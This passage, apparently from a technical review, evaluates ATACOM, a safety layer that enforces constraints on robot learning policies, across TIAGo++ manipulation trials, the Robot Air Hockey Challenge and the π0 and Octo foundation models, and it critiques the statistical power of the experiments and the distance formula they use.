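In their 2023 experiments on a TIAGo++ mobile manipulator, Liu and colleagues trained the policies entirely in simulation, with no learning on the robot. They kept ATACOM active when they ran the policies on hardware, using the learned distance functions as constraints.

In one task, the arm had to reach two objects on the shelves of a bookcase, one after the other. It started from random positions, and a motion capture system located the objects. An attempt succeeded if the hand stayed within 10 cm of the object for two seconds, with a time limit of 16.67 seconds. In 25 trials with different placements, the arm had no collisions. It reached each object about 90% of the time, in 6.5 seconds on average. Its final distance from the object averaged 3.8 cm for one object and 4.7 cm for the other.

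In the other task, the robot had to deliver a cup upright while a person looked at a phone and reached for an object on the same table, as if the robot weren't there. Liu and colleagues filled the cup with granulated sugar instead of water. The person behaved differently in each of the 25 trials. The robot delivered the cup without a spill in 96% of them and never touched the person. The smallest distance between them averaged 18.5 cm.

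Twenty-five trials without a collision are encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11%. In the simulated training for the cup task, the robot collided in roughly one episode in 430. At that rate, 25 trials would pass without a collision 94% of the time, so the real trials are too few to determine whether the finished policy was safer or less safe than the robot was during simulated training. The motion capture system also tracked the person more accurately than an ordinary camera would.

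### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge at NeurIPS 2023 let outside teams compare their methods on the same task. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest for two KUKA arms in which the ranking depended entirely on simulation. The teams developed their players in an ideal simulator, and the organisers tested these players in a modified one with disturbances, tracking failures and an altered robot model.

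The qualifying round had three tasks: hitting the puck into the goal, defending against a shot, and preparing the puck for a shot. Each task ran for 1,000 episodes. In each episode, a player received three penalty points if its mallet left the permitted area or height, two if it exceeded a joint's position limit, one if it exceeded a joint's speed limit, and up to two if it computed too slowly. The organisers didn't consider a player ready for a real robot if it received more than 500 points in any task.

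The organisers also entered two methods of their own, a planner and the 2021 version of ATACOM combined with reinforcement learning. The table shows them alongside four of the other entries. The overall score gives hitting and defending twice the weight of preparing.

| Player | Hit | Defend | Prepare | Penalty points in worst task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 327.5 | 73.8 |
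| RL3_polimi | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 920 | 41.0 |
| SpaceR | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 221 | 34.4 |
| Planning baseline | 12.8% | 25.4% | 66.3% | 352.5 | 28.5 |
| ATACOM baseline | 18.4% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 33 | 27.8 |
| Kalash Jain | 0.0% | 19.5% | 8.3% | 0 | 9.5 |

ATACOM scored about as well as the planner and received less than a tenth as many penalty points. If all 33 of its points were for the mallet leaving its permitted region, the mallet did so in 11 of 1,000 episodes. But a player that does very little can easily get a low penalty, as the last row shows, and ATACOM's overall score was less than 40% of the winner's. The winner relied mainly on optimal control and used learning for narrower tasks, such as predicting the puck's motion.

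RL3_polimi, a team with members from Politecnico di Milano, used ATACOM with SAC for some of its skills and optimised hand-written rules for others. It had only 1.5 penalty points in the defending task but 920 in the hitting task. Liu and colleagues blame the rules, which worked badly in situations that differed from training. The team did not develop ATACOM, but because it combined ATACOM with other methods, its results are a poor test of how well ATACOM itself works for other groups.

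After the contest, the organisers ran the tournament's three best players on the real robots and recorded two full games. None of these players used ATACOM. A separate safety layer checked every command before the arm carried it out and corrected small errors in the mallet's height. If the mallet flipped over, the layer lifted it and returned the arm to its starting position. The mallet also had a gas spring mount and a foam core that could give by a couple of centimetres, so a small height error wouldn't necessarily cause damage.

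All three players did considerably worse on the real robots than in simulation. One reason was a delay of about 40 milliseconds between measuring the state and carrying out the command. A mallet moving towards the edge of the table at 1 metre per second travels 4 cm in that time, so a command that was safe for the measured position may be unsafe by the time it takes effect. ATACOM would face the same problem, because its formula uses the measured state as if it were current.

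The organisers also measured in simulation which imperfections hurt the players' success most. An inaccurate robot model had little effect, because the controllers corrected most of the resulting errors. Lost tracking of the puck and disturbances from the airflow did much more harm. This is consistent with the 2025 study, in which the policy had to learn the uneven airflow, among other things, on the real table.

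### A safety layer for generalist policies

Generalist robot policies, also called robot foundation models, learn from large collections of demonstrations and can follow written instructions. They imitate what they have seen, so safe demonstrations don't guarantee safe behaviour in a new situation. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues passed the commands of two such models, π0 and Octo, through ATACOM, which neither model had trained with.

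Tölle and colleagues tested π0 on a real Franka arm that had to put fruit, balls and other objects into a box. They first fine-tuned the model on about 300 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely. The constraints kept the joints within their limits and kept spheres around the robot's links inside the workspace and away from obstacles. They located the obstacles using depth cameras and SAM2, a model that separates objects in images. For the evaluation, they drew the bounding boxes around the obstacles by hand so that the boxes would be reliable.

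The model produced actions at 15 Hz, while ATACOM recalculated the safe motion at 60 Hz. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 3.3 cm between the model's actions, but only 0.8 cm between ATACOM's corrections. A slow model can therefore work with a much faster safety layer, as long as the robot's state and the obstacles' positions are up to date.

Tölle and colleagues report that every attempt with ATACOM was safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table in the easiest task and knocked over obstacles in the two harder ones. ATACOM slightly raised the success rate in the easiest task, because an arm that doesn't hit the table can line up its grasp better. It lowered the success rate in the other two tasks, most clearly in the one with up to three obstacles. Successful attempts took 25 seconds on average with ATACOM and 23 without it. They give the results as percentages without the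 number of trials, so readers can't tell how low a collision rate the experiments could have detected.

The published formula for the distance between a sphere and an obstacle's box can also overestimate the gap. It uses the point on the sphere nearest to the centre of the box, which isn't always the point nearest to the box's surface. For example, if a sphere with a radius of 6 cm rests on top of a box 40 cm long and 20 cm high, directly above one end, the true gap is zero but the formula gives 2.3 cm. Drawing the boxes a few centimetres too large would compensate for this error.

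The formula also gives a distance of zero whenever the arm is inside a box, however deep it is, so the contraction term has almost nothing to correct. A signed distance would show how far the controller needs to move the arm back.

The measurements with Octo come from simulated air hockey. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 demonstrations from a planner that respected the constraints without using ATACOM, and ran 500 test episodes at each stage of training. Octo still violated the constraints heavily on its own, even though the demonstrations were safe. Adding ATACOM eliminated the violations, and Octo scored about as often.

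Tölle and colleagues then ran Octo with ATACOM on the real KUKA arm. They considered Octo alone too dangerous to try because it might hit the table hard. Motion capture tracked the puck, and a simulator recreated the scene to give the model the kind of image it had trained on. They report reasonable performance with the constraints strictly enforced, but give no success rate or violation count from the real arm. The team included several of ATACOM's developers, as did the teams behind the TIAGo++ experiments and the 2025 air hockey study.
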